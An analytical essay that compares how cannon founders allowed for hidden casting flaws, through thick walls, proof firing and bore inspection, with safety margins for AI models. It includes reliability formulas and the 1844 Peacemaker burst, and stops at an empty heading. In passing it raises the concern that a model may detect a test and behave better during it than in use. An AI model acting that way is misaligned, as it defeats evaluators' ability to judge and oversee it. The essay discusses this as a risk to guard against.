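# Thick-walled cannon and AI safety margins: how much extra margin do hidden flaws call for?

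## What a safety margin is and why hidden flaws call for a larger one

In the first half of the nineteenth century, nearly every cannon in service was cast in bronze or iron. The founder poured molten metal into a mould, let it cool and bored out the barrel. Inspectors could check the outside for flaws and, as *Gunfounding* describes, feel along the bore with a searcher, a wooden stave tipped with wire points that caught in any cavity. They could not inspect the metal between the two surfaces. Founders allowed for hidden flaws by making barrels much thicker than a sound barrel needed to be, and armies test-fired the guns with oversized charges before accepting them.

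Developers of large AI models have a similar problem. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, can have harmful tendencies that ordinary tests miss, and its developers cannot reliably find them by examining its internals. Should developers and regulators do as the gun founders did, and keep a wider safety margin than they would for a system they could inspect? The answer depends on how unseen flaws should affect the size of a margin, which structural engineers have worked out in some detail, and on whether a model has anything equivalent to the thickness of a gun's wall.

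### Load, strength and scatter

The load on a part is what it must bear in use, and its strength is the most it can bear before it fails. In a gun barrel, the load is the pressure of the burning powder against the wall, and the strength is the pressure that would burst it. A safety margin is the gap that a designer deliberately keeps between the expected load and the point at which a system fails or becomes unacceptably dangerous. A safety factor expresses this margin as strength divided by expected load, so a rope that breaks at 500 kilograms and carries 100 has a safety factor of 5. In a proof test, a part must withstand a load above its service load before anyone uses it.

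If every barrel had exactly the strength its designer intended, and every charge gave the expected pressure, a safety factor barely above 1 would be enough. Cast guns were much less uniform than that. Papacino d'Antoni's eighteenth-century work *A treatise on gun-powder, a treatise on fire-arms* reported a "remarkable difference" in resistance between guns by the same founder, and blamed founders who mixed their metals without any regular system. Treadwell's *On the Practicability of Constructing Cannon of Great Caliber* (1856) warned that good cast iron was as strong as bronze but less consistent.

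Better mixing could not cure all of this, because some flaws arise in the casting itself. *Cannon*, an article in the 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, describes a test in which gunmakers formed bars from the metal of one cast and loaded them until they broke. The test showed how strong the metal was but was not a satisfactory measure of the gun's strength, because a large mass cools and solidifies unevenly, and the resulting defects can be so local that they escape notice.

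A hidden flaw is a defect that the available inspection does not reveal. Two guns from the same mould may look alike but burst at quite different pressures because one has a cavity near the breech. Across a batch, hidden flaws somewhat lower the average strength and widen the scatter in strength between parts that nobody can tell apart. Modern castings show the same pattern. *Characterization and Analysis of Porosities in High Pressure Die Cast Aluminum* reports that pores and oxide films in die-cast aluminium reduce fatigue strength and cause significant scatter in fatigue life, the number of load cycles a part survives. Work cited in *Walker Parameter for Mean Stress Correction in Fatigue Testing* links the spread of those lives directly to the sizes of the largest defects.

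### How scatter sets the margin

Engineers can calculate the required margin from how much strength and load vary from case to case. The idea is at least as old as *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1961), which defined the safety factor using the distribution of the ratio of strength to load.

Suppose strength and load vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The logarithm of strength over load then also follows a bell curve, centred on the logarithm of median strength over median load. A part fails when load exceeds strength, which makes this logarithm negative. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-547* (1995) gives the width of the curve as √(ln(1 + Vr²) + ln(1 + Vs²)), where Vr and Vs are the relative scatters of strength and load (the standard deviation of each divided by its mean).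 The formula squares each scatter before combining them, so the larger one has a disproportionate effect on the width.

What remains is to choose how far the centre of the curve should sit from zero. Engineers count this distance in standard deviations and call it the reliability index, here b. Setting the centre at b standard deviations and undoing the logarithm gives the margin:

median strength ÷ median load = exp( b × √( ln(1 + Vr²) + ln(1 + Vs²) ) )

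This rearranges an equation in *Calibration to Determine Load and Resistance Factors for Geotechnical and Structural Design* (Allen, Nowak and Bathurst, 2005), a guide for engineers who set the safety factors in bridge codes. An index of 3 corresponds to about one failure in 740, rounded in the guide to 1 in 1,000, and an index of 3.5 to roughly 1 in 5,000. Designers aim for 3.5 in steel and concrete girders but accept about 2.3 for a single pile in a foundation of five or more, because the neighbouring piles can carry its load if it fails.

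If b = 3 and load and strength both vary by 10%, median strength must be about 1.5 times median load. If the load still varies by 10% but strength varies by 25%, the ratio rises to 2.2, and at 50% it rises to 4.3. Designers must therefore make parts with 50% scatter nearly three times as strong as parts with 10% scatter, even though the average part is no worse, because they cannot pick out the few weak ones.

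By the same arithmetic, a designer who does not know about the flaws and believes that strength varies by 10% will choose a ratio of about 1.5 and expect one part in 740 to fail. If strength actually varies by 25%, one part in 18 will fail, about forty times as many, even though the design and everything an inspector can see are the same.

These figures also depend on the shape of the distribution, and more so as scatter grows. Ngamcharoen and Ouypornprasert (2008), in *The Concept of Asymptotic Coefficients of Variation of Structural Response*, examined the case in which strength follows an ordinary bell curve instead of a lognormal distribution. In that case, the required safety factor rises without limit as the scatter in strength approaches 1/b. At an index b of 3.09, or one failure in 1,000, no safety factor is large enough once that scatter exceeds about 32%. The third column below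 uses their equation with b = 3 and a load scatter of 10%.

| Scatter of strength | Ratio needed, lognormal | Ratio needed, ordinary bell curve | Failures if the ratio stays at about 1.5 (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 in 740 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1 in 18 |
| 50% | 4.3 | none suffices | 1 in 5 |

The weakest parts account for the difference. On an ordinary bell curve with 50% scatter, about one part in 44 has a strength of zero or less. No real part has negative strength, but a foundry where one casting in 44 has a crack right through the wall would be in much the same position. Making every casting proportionally thicker would not change the share that are worthless. A larger margin protects against parts that are somewhat weaker than they look, but does little about those that a flaw has left with almost no strength.

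### Where the formula applies

Dividing strength by load makes sense only if both lie on one scale. In a gun they do, since pressure measures both.

Choosing a margin also requires knowing how widely the values scatter. Allen and colleagues warn that a reliability calculation is only as good as its data, and where the data are doubtful they advise engineers to favour levels of safety that have worked in the past. Bridge designers can do this because many bridges have stood for a long time. AI developers have no such long record, and each new generation of models differs from the last.

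The formula also treats flaws as unrelated to the load, which is often untrue. In guns cast the old way, according to Research Press' *Big Guns*, the loose crystalline structure at the centre of the metal ended up at the breech, where firing strained the gun most. A flaw's importance can also depend on the kind of load. In tests on an aluminium alloy that the Walker paper cites, pores smaller than 400 micrometres did not affect fatigue strength when the load alternated evenly between pulling and pushing, but pores as small as about 50 micrometres did when the load only pulled. An engineer who tested with the alternating load would have passed castings that were unsafe under the pulling load.

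Finally, the part that goes into service must be the same as the part that passed the test. Proof firing could damage a gun. Encyclopaedia Britannica objected that a proof charge shows a gun's strength before the firing, not after it, and that some guns that had passed later burst under quite moderate charges. With AI models, the worry is instead that a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use.

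### Hidden flaws in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how developers train such networks. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. A loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers repeat this over a body of text on the scale of the internet. They then train the model further for particular tasks, using examples of good answers or rewards for good behaviour.

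Training sets a model's weights to whatever values lowered the loss, and no programmer specifies what an individual weight should do. A low loss in training does not guarantee good behaviour on new inputs. A hidden flaw in a model is therefore a tendency, missed by the developers' tests, to behave harmfully in some circumstances.

Such a flaw is hidden in a different way from a cavity in iron, which was inside the wall where the founder could not get at it. The developer can print out every weight but has no dependable way to work out the model's behaviour from them. The National Academies' report notes that researchers can see that a network picks out informative features of its input but have difficulty determining how it defines them. It concludes that nobody can inspect the internals to find errors or gaps in what the training data covered. Interpretability research aims to change this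 by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

Testing a neural network from the outside shows less than load-testing a sound piece of metal. A sound steel bar that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so one trial at a high load covers all the lower ones. A neural network's inputs have no such order, so a correct answer on one input is some evidence about similar inputs but does not guarantee correct answers on them. In an example that the National Academies reproduce, an image classifier called AlexNet correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, then labels it an ostrich after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice.

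Scatter also has to be reinterpreted for AI models. Castings from one mould differ from each other, but copies of one model have identical weights and so identical flaws. A second copy therefore cannot make up for the failure of the first, as a neighbouring pile can. For a model, the nearest thing to Vr is uncertainty about the model itself, meaning how differently two models might behave in use if both had passed the same tests. Nobody has measured this the way engineers measure the strength of concrete, by breaking many samples.

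### More margin, harder tests, better inspection

According to a problem set from Princeton University's *Risk Assessment and Management* course, engineers can often do little about the load, but they can make failure less likely by raising the average strength of their parts or reducing its variability. Raising the average means adding margin. They can reduce variability by testing harder, so that weak parts break before entering service, or by inspecting better, to find flawed parts and reject or repair them.

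In the batch with 25% scatter and a strength ratio of about 1.5, one part in 18 fails. Thickening every part until the ratio reaches 2.2 would cut failures to one in 740. An inspection good enough to cut the scatter to 10% would achieve the same rate without any thickening. A proof test at 1.3 times the median load would destroy about a quarter of the batch, but if the test did not damage the survivors, only about one in 4,000 of them would then fail under a service load.

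All of these have counterparts in AI. A developer adds margin by stopping short of the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, or by putting strong safeguards in place before tests show a need for them. Harder testing means putting more effort into elicitation, which is getting a model to show the most it can do, since a half-hearted test makes a model look weaker than it is. Better inspection means progress in interpretability. Any of these may be worth doing, but in the gun example we could work out how much wall a given amount of inspection replaces because the scatter was measured on a single scale of pressure. A developer who wants to give up some margin in return for better tests needs another basis for deciding how much.

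## Cast guns before 1850: thick walls, overcharged test firings and bore inspection

Gun founders based the thickness of a barrel's wall on its calibre, the diameter of the bore. Luis Collado, a royal engineer in the Spanish army, described the practice in 1592. In *The Characteristics of Cannon*'s tables for guns of that period, the wall of a common culverin, a long gun for distant targets, is eight eighths of a calibre thick at the vent, where the gunner lit the charge, and tapers to three and a half eighths towards the muzzle. The wall of a cast-iron cannon is ten eighths of a calibre thick at the vent and five eighths towards the muzzle, because cast iron was weaker than bronze.

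British designers still worked this way in the 1730s, when Surveyor-General Armstrong drew up the formulae that *The Characteristics of Cannon* reproduces. Armstrong made the wall 16 parts thick at the vent and reduced it in steps to 8 parts at the end of the chase, the long front section of the barrel. A part was a sixteenth of the calibre for a bronze gun and a fourteenth for an iron one, so the wall at the vent was 1.0 calibre thick in bronze and about 1.14 in iron. A 9-pounder, which fired a 9-pound ball, had a bore of 4.2 inches, so its wall at the vent was 4.2 inches thick in bronze or 4.8 inches in iron.

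These rules did not account for powder pressure or the quality of a particular founder's metal. Founders and gunners did know the weight of the charge, and they matched it to the thickness of the wall. Gunners loaded a thick "double-fortified" Spanish culverin with the full weight of its ball in powder, a "legitimate" one with four-fifths of that weight and a thin "bastard" one with two-thirds. They therefore used much of the extra thickness to fire heavier charges instead of keeping it as a margin.

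The weight of the charge was also a poor guide to the load on the wall. In *The Art of Gunnery* (1647), Nye, the master gunner of Worcester, describes a 1644 trial of an iron gun whose wall was two inches thick around the charge. He first loaded four pounds of weak, old-fashioned powder, which filled nine inches of the bore, and the gun fired safely. He then loaded a little under a pound and a quarter of fine powder. By his powder-testing engine this charge was only slightly stronger than the first, but it filled less than three inches of the bore, and the gun broke in pieces. Nye thought the gun broke because the shorter charge had only 15 pounds of metal around it, while the longer one had 47. More likely, the fine powder burned faster in a smaller space and so reached a higher pressure. The first shot may also have weakened the gun, and a trial on a single barrel cannot separate these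 causes.

Powder had been getting stronger for centuries. By Nye's account, saltpetre made up a third of the mixture in 1380 and three-quarters of the best powder in the 1640s, and guns from the earlier period would burst if loaded with any powder but that of their own day. A wall thick enough for the powder in use when the gun was cast could therefore be too thin for later powder.

### How the British accepted a gun

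The Board of Ordnance, the government body that armed the British services, tested its guns at Woolwich. The Encyclopaedia Britannica article of 1860 describes the procedure. Inspectors first weighed and measured the gun and checked that the bore was the right width and lined up with the gun's axis. They then fired it twice with an oversized charge, a single ball and two tight wads.

Inspectors then looked for damage from the firing. They condemned the gun if the searcher caught in a cavity that was too deep; *Gunfounding* puts the limit at a ninth of an inch. Next they forced water into the bore with an engine and watched for any that seeped through the metal. Finally they used a mirror to light the bore with sunlight and looked for fine cracks, which held water and showed up wet. If one gun in a lot burst, all the others had to go through proof again.

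The proof charge for a 24-pounder was 18 pounds of powder, 2.25 times the service charge. A 12-pounder had to withstand 12 pounds, three times its service charge. The pressure on the wall rises by less than the charge, so these multiples are not safety factors. In the 1740s the English mathematician Benjamin Robins found by experiment that the pressure of powder gas is proportional to its density, according to the encyclopaedia article *Gunnery*. Three times the powder takes up about three times the length of bore, so its gas is less than three times as dense.

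Other countries tested their guns differently. The French and Belgians used powder weighing half as much as the ball, proportionally less than the British, but loaded two balls, which doubled the weight the gas had to move. The Swedes fired between three and ten rounds. These tests showed whether a gun met each army's standard, but not the pressure at which it would burst.

### Refusals at Woolwich

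Two proof books survive from 1780 and 1781, when the American war had forced the Board to buy from founders with little experience of casting guns. *Concealed plugs and rotten trunnions* (Brown, 2001) gives the totals for each supplier.

| Founder | Guns presented | Guns refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Matthews | 1,623 | 77 | 5% |
| Walkers of Masborough | 1,417 | 70 | 5% |
| Anthony Bacon | 867 | 126 | 15% |
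| John Wilkinson, through the Harrisons | 865 | 83 | 10% |
| John Wilkinson, through George Knott | 169 | 1 | under 1% |
| John Cookson | 553 | 85 | 15% |
| David Tanner | 112 | 95 | 85% |

Together these founders presented 5,606 guns and had 537 refused, or 96 in a thousand. The true share of bad castings was probably higher, because founders withdrew doubtful guns before proof when they could and sold them to merchant ships. But after a more severe proof, the Board accepted many of the 83 guns it had first refused from the Harrisons.

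The Encyclopaedia Britannica gives a ten-year average for the mid-nineteenth century of 108 rejections per thousand guns, 64 at the instrumental examination and another 44 at the test firing. The overall rate had hardly changed in seventy years, but the Board had raised its standards over that time, so the castings may still have improved.

The Board tested Tanner's guns more harshly once it had reason to suspect hidden flaws. One burst at proof in June 1781, and the master founders of the Royal Foundry examined the pieces and reported that the part which gave way was "full of dirt". The Board then had five of Tanner's guns tried "in the severest manner". In August four more burst, out of 35 presented, and the Board condemned the lot. After Tanner protested, it agreed to keep ten guns that had survived the harsher proof, and offered to take others only if he paid for the same test. Tanner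 agreed, then withdrew because of the cost. That December the Admiralty reported that one of his guns had burst in a fight with two Dutch privateers.

In 1783 Thomas Blomefield, the Inspector of Artillery, had one of Tanner's 24-pounders cut apart and found five iron screws that someone had inserted in the bore to fill cavities. Inspectors then found concealed defects in fourteen guns that the Board had already accepted. When Tanner's agent presented another fifty in 1787, seventeen failed outright and three appeared to have screws in them, but Blomefield could not be certain without cutting into the metal. The Board rejected all fifty. According to Brown, the agent took guns returned from Woolwich, shipped them to Istanbul and sold them there.

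The Board never asked Tanner for thicker guns in these dealings. Instead, it tested harder, cut a suspect gun open, and finally treated a few doubtful barrels as grounds for refusing every gun from the same maker. The Board's rules on wall thickness were the same for a founder with 5% of guns refused as for one with 85%. If the Board had wanted its margins to reflect the risk of hidden flaws, Tanner's guns were an obvious case for thicker walls.

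### Did proof weaken the guns it passed?

Some guns passed proof but later burst in service. If proof had not damaged them, either service strained them in a way that the two test shots had not, for example through long firing, or they had weakened since they were cast.

The Encyclopaedia Britannica article argues that proof itself can damage a gun. Cast iron has little elasticity, so an extreme charge can injure it permanently, and the injury may lie where neither the searcher nor the water test can reach. If 44 guns in a thousand failed the firing, many more had probably suffered damage that nobody detected. The article singles out the proof of smaller guns as excessive. A 24-pounder weighed 233 times as much as its ball and a 12-pounder only 196 times, yet the 12-pounder had to withstand a larger multiple of its service charge.

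The argument is plausible, but the figure of 44 is weak support for it because it counts only the guns that could not withstand the proof charge. It doesn't measure how close the others came to failing. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often proved and unproved guns from the same foundry burst, but the British proved every gun they accepted, so they had no unproved guns in service.

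Proof also had benefits. Those 44 guns failed a firing test done in addition to the instrumental examination, and without the firing some of them would have gone to ships and batteries. Guns that passed could last a long time. At the siege of Badajoz each British 24-pounder fired about 1,250 rounds, and the same article reports that this did the guns no harm. The Board also learned from proof which founders to avoid, which would have been useful even if every test had shortened a gun's life a little.

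As an alternative, the Encyclopaedia Britannica recommends firing a few rounds with a moderate charge, combined with knowledge of the metal and of the care taken in casting and boring. It acknowledges that this would require an artillery officer in charge of the foundry, as in Spain, where the government had set up its own works at Trubia. The British bought from private contractors, at least one of whom had delivered guns with screws in the bore. A severe firing test made sense for such a buyer, though using three times the service charge is harder to justify. AI regulators face a similar choice between testing a finished model and supervising the company that trains it.

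### Why the walls were so thick

Some of the thickness was probably a response to hidden flaws. Armstrong's iron guns had walls 14% thicker than the bronze ones. *The Characteristics of Cannon* attributes the difference to the greater toughness of bronze, but iron also varied more in strength, and part of the 14% may have been an allowance for that scatter. The allowance would have been small, since the lognormal formula calls for nearly 50% more strength when scatter rises from 10% to 25%, and extra thickness adds very little strength past a certain point.

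Founders and gunners also gave other reasons for thick walls. Papacino d'Antoni held that the walls could be much thinner in places without any risk of bursting if they only had to withstand the pressure of the powder, but that they also had to withstand the ball striking the sides of the bore on its way out. The evidence came from more than 100 guns that such blows had ruined. Where the founder had based the gun's proportions on the diameter of the bore, even a violent blow caused no crack or bulge. Where he had based them on the diameter of the ball, which was a few per cent smaller, the metal bulged near the muzzle, and the muzzle dropped at the next round. Because all these guns were already damaged, they cannot show how often such blows happened. But a difference of a few per cent in thickness seems to have mattered a great deal, and sound castings had to withstand these blows just as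 flawed ones did.

John Müller, the master gunner of Woolwich, published new designs for British guns in 1756. He wrote that accidents would happen with iron guns despite every precaution, "either by the mismanagement of the sailors, or by frosty weather", which made the iron brittle. He preferred bronze for ships, even though a bronze 24-pounder cost £156 and an iron one £75.

Müller's own proportions also count against hidden flaws as the main reason for thick walls. *The Characteristics of Cannon* lists both the light field guns and the ship guns as cast iron, with charges of about a third of the ball's weight. The wall at the vent was 0.64 of a calibre thick in the field gun and a full calibre in the ship gun, though a founder could not see flaws inside either gun any better than in the other. The obvious difference is that armies had to haul their field guns overland, while ships carried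 theirs.

A heavy gun recoils less, so even a founder with flawless metal would have had to keep much of the weight. For the same ball and charge, a gun of half the weight recoils at twice the speed, and its carriage must absorb twice the energy. In 1813 a company at St Etienne offered the French government guns of forged iron, and the one it sent for trial recoiled as much as 35 feet. The Encyclopaedia Britannica article says that good forged guns can certainly be made, but that such light ones are unfit for field use with ordinary charges because of the recoil and the damage to their carriages. It predicts that the British authorities will reject lightened iron guns for the same reason.

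Cannon make safety margins look easier to accept than they are in AI development. The extra metal in a heavy fortress gun was there partly to hold the gun still, and it also made the gun stronger. The added weight was little trouble in a fortress. A developer that stops short of a dangerous level of ability gives up ability it wanted, and usually has no second use for the margin.

Custom also accounts for some of the metal. Collado complained that founders followed the whims of princes or their own inexpert opinions. Müller thought the mouldings around British guns were useless, but he still specified the size and place of each one because he knew how reluctant people were to accept anything new. *Gunnery*, written after 1757, reports that the proportions of the best guns had changed little in two hundred years. According to Research Press, rules of thumb for choosing and casting the metal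 were still the only safeguard against explosions during the Crimean War in the 1850s.

A customary rule can make some allowance for hidden flaws even if nobody intended it to. Founders who cast their guns too thin would have seen more of them burst, and proportions that lasted for two centuries presumably left enough metal for the usual bad castings. Proof firing also required thicker walls, because a gun had to survive a charge much larger than its service charge before it could be used. Both effects depended on long experience with similar guns.

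### Solid casting and the weight of guns

Until the eighteenth century, founders cast guns hollow, around a core that formed the bore. Maritz, a Swiss founder, cast them solid and drilled out the bore, and gave up hollow casting at Strasbourg in 1744–45. In Britain, Anthony Bacon proposed solid casting in 1774 on behalf of John Wilkinson, and *British Gunfounding after the Weald* records that the Board ordered it for all cannon after tests favoured it. By 1860, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, experience had shown that solid-cast guns were stronger, less likely to burst and had fewer cavities in the bore.

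Maritz looked for a metal that was easy to bore, and as a result so many guns failed at proof that some French founders went back to hollow casting for a time. In Britain, most of the old gunfounders of the Weald, in south-east England, would not pay for boring mills and left the trade. Tanner was among the newcomers who replaced them.

If founders had made walls thick mainly because of hidden flaws, guns should have become lighter once castings improved. The table gives the weight of metal per pound of shot, calculated where necessary from weights in *The Characteristics of Cannon* and the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

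| Gun | Pounds of metal per pound of shot | Service charge as a share of the shot's weight |
|---|---|---|
| English culverin, 16th century | 269 | two-thirds |
| English cannon, 16th century | 100 | just under half |
| Spanish cast-iron guns, 1592 | 300 | – |
| Müller's ship guns, 1756 | 146 | about a third |
| Müller's heaviest garrison guns, 1756 | 172 | – |
| British iron 24-pounder, 1860 | 233 | a third |
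| British iron 12-pounder, 1860 | 196 | a third |
| French forged-iron 24-pounder, early 19th century | 78 | – |

The British 24-pounder of 1860 was cast solid and had passed every test at Woolwich, yet it had 60% more metal relative to its shot than the ship guns Müller had designed before Britain adopted solid casting. Müller had saved weight by reducing the charge and trimming the outside of the barrel. The later gun was much heavier even though it fired a similar charge for its size. Some of the extra metal may have made the barrel longer, and the proof charge and recoil were both reasons to keep the rest.

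Müller was not the only one who thought guns carried unnecessary metal. A late sixteenth-century French manuscript, in Making and Knowing's *Gunner*, explains how founders thinned the front half of a cannon to save seven or eight hundredweight, and says the gun was no less secure for it. In *A proposal for increasing the strength of the British navy* (1747), Robins wanted to replace every naval gun from the 18-pounder down with one of equal weight and larger bore, which would leave less metal for each pound of shot. Neither change depended on a better way of finding flaws.

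The best-known reduction in gun weight after founders began boring barrels from solid castings was Gribeauval's reform of the French field artillery in the 1760s. Gribeauval also shortened the barrels and cut the powder charges, so sounder castings alone cannot explain the lighter guns. Müller's designs likewise reduced both the weight and the charge.

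## Why thicker guns still burst: the Peacemaker of 1844 and Rodman's castings

On 28 February 1844, the USS *Princeton* took about 350 guests down the Potomac to watch it fire its largest gun, the Peacemaker. The gun was made of wrought iron, with a 12-inch bore and a wall about a foot thick. Its breech burst on the third shot of the day, killing Secretary of State Abel Upshur, Secretary of the Navy Thomas Gilmer and at least four other people. The ship also carried the Oregon, a thinner gun of the same bore, which had cracked during its trials but never burst.

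### A cracked gun and a thicker one

Robert Stockton, the *Princeton*'s captain, ordered the Oregon from the Mersey ironworks in England and tested it at Sandy Hook, near New York. After the first firings, men preparing to mount the gun noticed a crack opposite the powder chamber, and Stockton strengthened the breech with iron bands 3½ inches thick. According to the *USS Princeton* article in Grace's Guide, an industrial history reference, the Swedish engineer John Ericsson, who designed the ship's engines, shrank the bands on in two layers and staggered the joints. The American engineer Holley reports in *A Treatise on Ordnance and Armor* (1865) that the gun fired afterwards without injury.

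Stockton wanted a second gun, and Ward's forge in New York made the Peacemaker from American iron, which was reputed to be stronger than English iron. The gun had no bands, but a naval court of inquiry, whose findings the U.S. Naval Institute reprints, judged that an extra 12 inches of thickness at the breech was far more than enough to make up for their absence. Taylor's *The Princeton Disaster* (1984) also describes the Peacemaker as a foot thicker than the Oregon and about 9,000 pounds heavier.

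The Peacemaker's extra foot must have been in its diameter. An 1843 newspaper report quoted by Grace's Guide gives its breech as three feet across. With a 12-inch bore, that leaves 12 inches of wall on each side, so if the extra foot had been in the wall thickness, the Oregon would have had no wall. An extra foot of diameter means six more inches of wall on each side, so the Oregon's barrel would have been about two feet across without its bands.

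The weights fit this only roughly. The replacement for the Peacemaker that the Mersey works forged in 1845 had the same bore, measured 28 inches across and weighed 16,700 pounds. Thickened in proportion to three feet across, it would weigh about 30,000 pounds, not far from the Peacemaker's 27,334. But a difference of 9,000 pounds would put the Oregon at about 18,000 pounds, which seems heavy for a two-foot breech, so the one-foot difference is probably a round figure.

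Stockton proved the Peacemaker with charges of up to 50 pounds of powder, then wrote that he did not think any charge could injure it. Holley says the gun burst after only a few discharges, so the proof was short. An inspection inside and out after an earlier demonstration found no defects. A 25-pound charge, half of what the gun had already withstood, burst it, and Taylor writes that the inquiry could not readily explain this. The earlier shots may have opened up flaws inside the breech, the kind of damage that critics of British proof firing worried about.

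The court cleared Stockton and his crew. It said they were confident partly because the Oregon's trials had convinced everyone involved that a wrought-iron gun would simply open when it failed, while a cast-iron one would fly apart. But the Peacemaker flew apart, throwing half of its breech over the bow and a piece weighing about 2,000 pounds onto the deck. The belief rested on a single crack in the Oregon, which a different forge had made from different iron. An AI developer who expects a new model to fail as mildly as an earlier one did may be relying on similar evidence.

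The US Army had already tried two small wrought-iron guns in 1832 and concluded that the material was unsuitable, because it was hard to weld the parts together perfectly and even harder to tell whether the welds were perfect. A committee of the House of Representatives found that Stockton had obtained his guns without the advice of the Navy's ordnance officers, and recommended that no unusual and dangerous weapon enter service until those officers had approved it.

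### Inside the broken breech

The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined the fragments, and Holley summarises its report. Ward's smiths had stacked 30 iron bars, each four inches square, and welded them into a shaft about 20 inches thick. They then welded on curved iron segments weighing 200 to 800 pounds each, in two layers over the breech. The work took 45½ days, and the iron was more or less hot throughout.

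Many of the pieces had never joined. The committee could still see some of the original bars in the broken surface, and it found patches of scale where the metal should have joined, one of them ten inches by three. A gap ran all the way round one fragment, between an inner and an outer layer of the wall. The examiners poured oil in at one side, and it came out at another after travelling about three feet through the iron. In one place the gap was a quarter of an inch wide, and a wire went in ten inches.

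The metal between the seams was also weak. Bars of the original iron broke at an average of 46,950 pounds per square inch, and samples from the gun averaged 28% less. A sample from the interior, pulled across the grain as the powder gas would have pulled it, broke at 23,700, about half the original strength. The iron had been good, but the forging had weakened it. When the committee hammered pieces of the gun down into small bars, their strength rose to nearly 60,000.

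The committee blamed the long heating and a hammer that was too light for such a mass. According to Grace's Guide, the heat let the grains of the metal grow and impurities collect between them, and the forge admitted that its hammer was too small. But Holley notes that the British engineer James Longridge doubted that long heating alone weakens iron or that hammering can restore it. The committee's samples are good evidence that hammering can restore weakened iron, but they can't separate the effect of the heat from that of too little hammering.

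Large forgings generally had this trouble. Holley cites tests in which good English rolled bars broke at about 65,000 pounds per square inch, while metal from large crankshafts broke at between 38,000 and 48,000, depending on the shaft and the direction of the pull. The engineer Robert Mallet had two masses of iron forged about 2½ feet thick for a pair of giant mortars. Both appeared sound, but when workmen bored into the centre after they had cooled, they found cracks two or three feet long and more than half as wide as the forging. The outside had cooled and stiffened first, and the inside had then torn as it shrank. Mallet concluded that any solid forging above a certain size must crack in this way.

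The Peacemaker's extra thickness made hidden flaws more likely. A thicker gun needed more welds, more time in the furnace and heavier hammer blows to reach the centre, and it buried any bad weld deeper.

Popular accounts blame Stockton for the Peacemaker and credit Ericsson with the sound gun. Lee Pearson, a historian who reviewed the evidence in 1966, found that Ericsson had been closely involved with both. According to Grace's Guide's summary of the case, the owners of the foundry that bored the Peacemaker swore that Ericsson had supplied the drawings and personally supervised the boring and finishing. The owners had their own reputation to protect, but others testified that Ericsson had examined the gun after its proof shots. If the owners' account is right, Ericsson helped make the Peacemaker without hoops after he had already used hoops to repair a smaller gun.

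### Lamé's limit

Even in flawless metal, thickness has a limited effect. The French mathematician Gabriel Lamé worked out this effect for thick cylinders. Let a barrel have inner radius a and outer radius b, and let p be the pressure of the powder gas. At a distance r from the centre, the metal carries a hoop stress h, a pull around the circumference that tends to split the barrel lengthwise. Each layer also presses on the next with a radial pressure q, which equals p at the bore and falls to zero at the outer surface.

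Consider a thin ring of metal at radius r. The pressure on its inner face pushes outward, the pressure on its outer face pushes inward, and the ring's own hoop stress has to supply the difference:

h = −q − r × dq/dr

A flat slice of the barrel stays flat under pressure, so every layer changes in length by the same amount. In an elastic metal this requires h − q to have the same value at every radius. Putting the two conditions together gives

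h = A + B/r² and q = B/r² − A

where A and B are constants. The pressures at the two surfaces fix them: A = pa²/(b² − a²) and B = pa²b²/(b² − a²). The hoop stress is greatest at the bore, where r = a. Writing k for b/a, the outer radius over the inner, its value there is

peak hoop stress = p × (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)

A wall one calibre thick has k = 3, because the calibre is twice the inner radius.

| Wall thickness | Hoop stress at the bore | Hoop stress at the outer surface | Metal, compared with a one-calibre wall |
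|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ calibre | 2.60p | 1.60p | 0.16 |
| ½ calibre | 1.67p | 0.67p | 0.38 |
| 1 calibre | 1.25p | 0.25p | 1 |
| 2 calibres | 1.08p | 0.08p | 3 |
| Without limit | approaches p | approaches 0 | – |

Thickening the wall from one calibre to two triples the metal but reduces the peak stress by only 13%. No thickness brings that stress below the pressure in the bore, so a barrel of brittle metal cannot hold a pressure greater than the metal's tensile strength. The outer metal is too far from the bore to help much. Captain Blakely, a gun designer whom Holley quotes, asked readers to imagine a rubber cylinder with a 10-inch bore and a 10-inch wall. Stretching the bore by one part in 10 stretches the outside by only one part in 86.

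The steelmaker Krupp used Lamé's result to sell guns. In an 1861 circular that Holley reprints, he gave cast iron a strength of 19,000 pounds per square inch and calculated that any cast-iron gun would burst above 1,266 atmospheres, however thick its wall. For his own steel, at 120,000 pounds, the limit was 8,000 atmospheres. Krupp chose figures that favoured steel. American founders were using iron of about 30,000 pounds, and the steel of a Krupp gun that burst at Woolwich tested at only 72,000. Those strengths give limits of about 2,000 atmospheres for iron and 4,800 for steel, which a thicker wall still cannot raise.

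Lamé's result also limits how much a founder could allow for hidden flaws by thickening the wall. By the lognormal formula, guarding against a 25% scatter instead of 10% takes nearly 50% more strength, but thickening a one-calibre wall can make the gun at most 25% stronger. A founder who wanted to protect against that much scatter had to find better metal, build the gun differently or use smaller charges.

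The Peacemaker's extra thickness reduced its peak stress by less than the damage to its iron reduced its strength. If the Oregon's barrel was two feet across, its peak stress before hooping was 1.67p, and the Peacemaker's, at 1.25p, was a quarter lower. If the Oregon was closer to the 28 inches of the 1845 replacement, the Peacemaker's peak stress was only about 14% lower. The iron inside the Peacemaker, however, had lost half of its strength across the grain. On these figures, the gun would have burst at about two-thirds of the pressure that a two-foot barrel could hold if its iron had kept its original strength, even without counting the open seams.

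This comparison is rough because Lamé assumed an elastic metal. Sound wrought iron stretches before it breaks, which passes some of the load outward, so a gun made of it could hold more pressure than his formula suggests. The Peacemaker's iron had probably lost much of this advantage. An iron expert told the court of inquiry that the metal's fibrous quality was wholly gone and that the broken pieces were a mass of large crystals.

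### How hoops get round the limit

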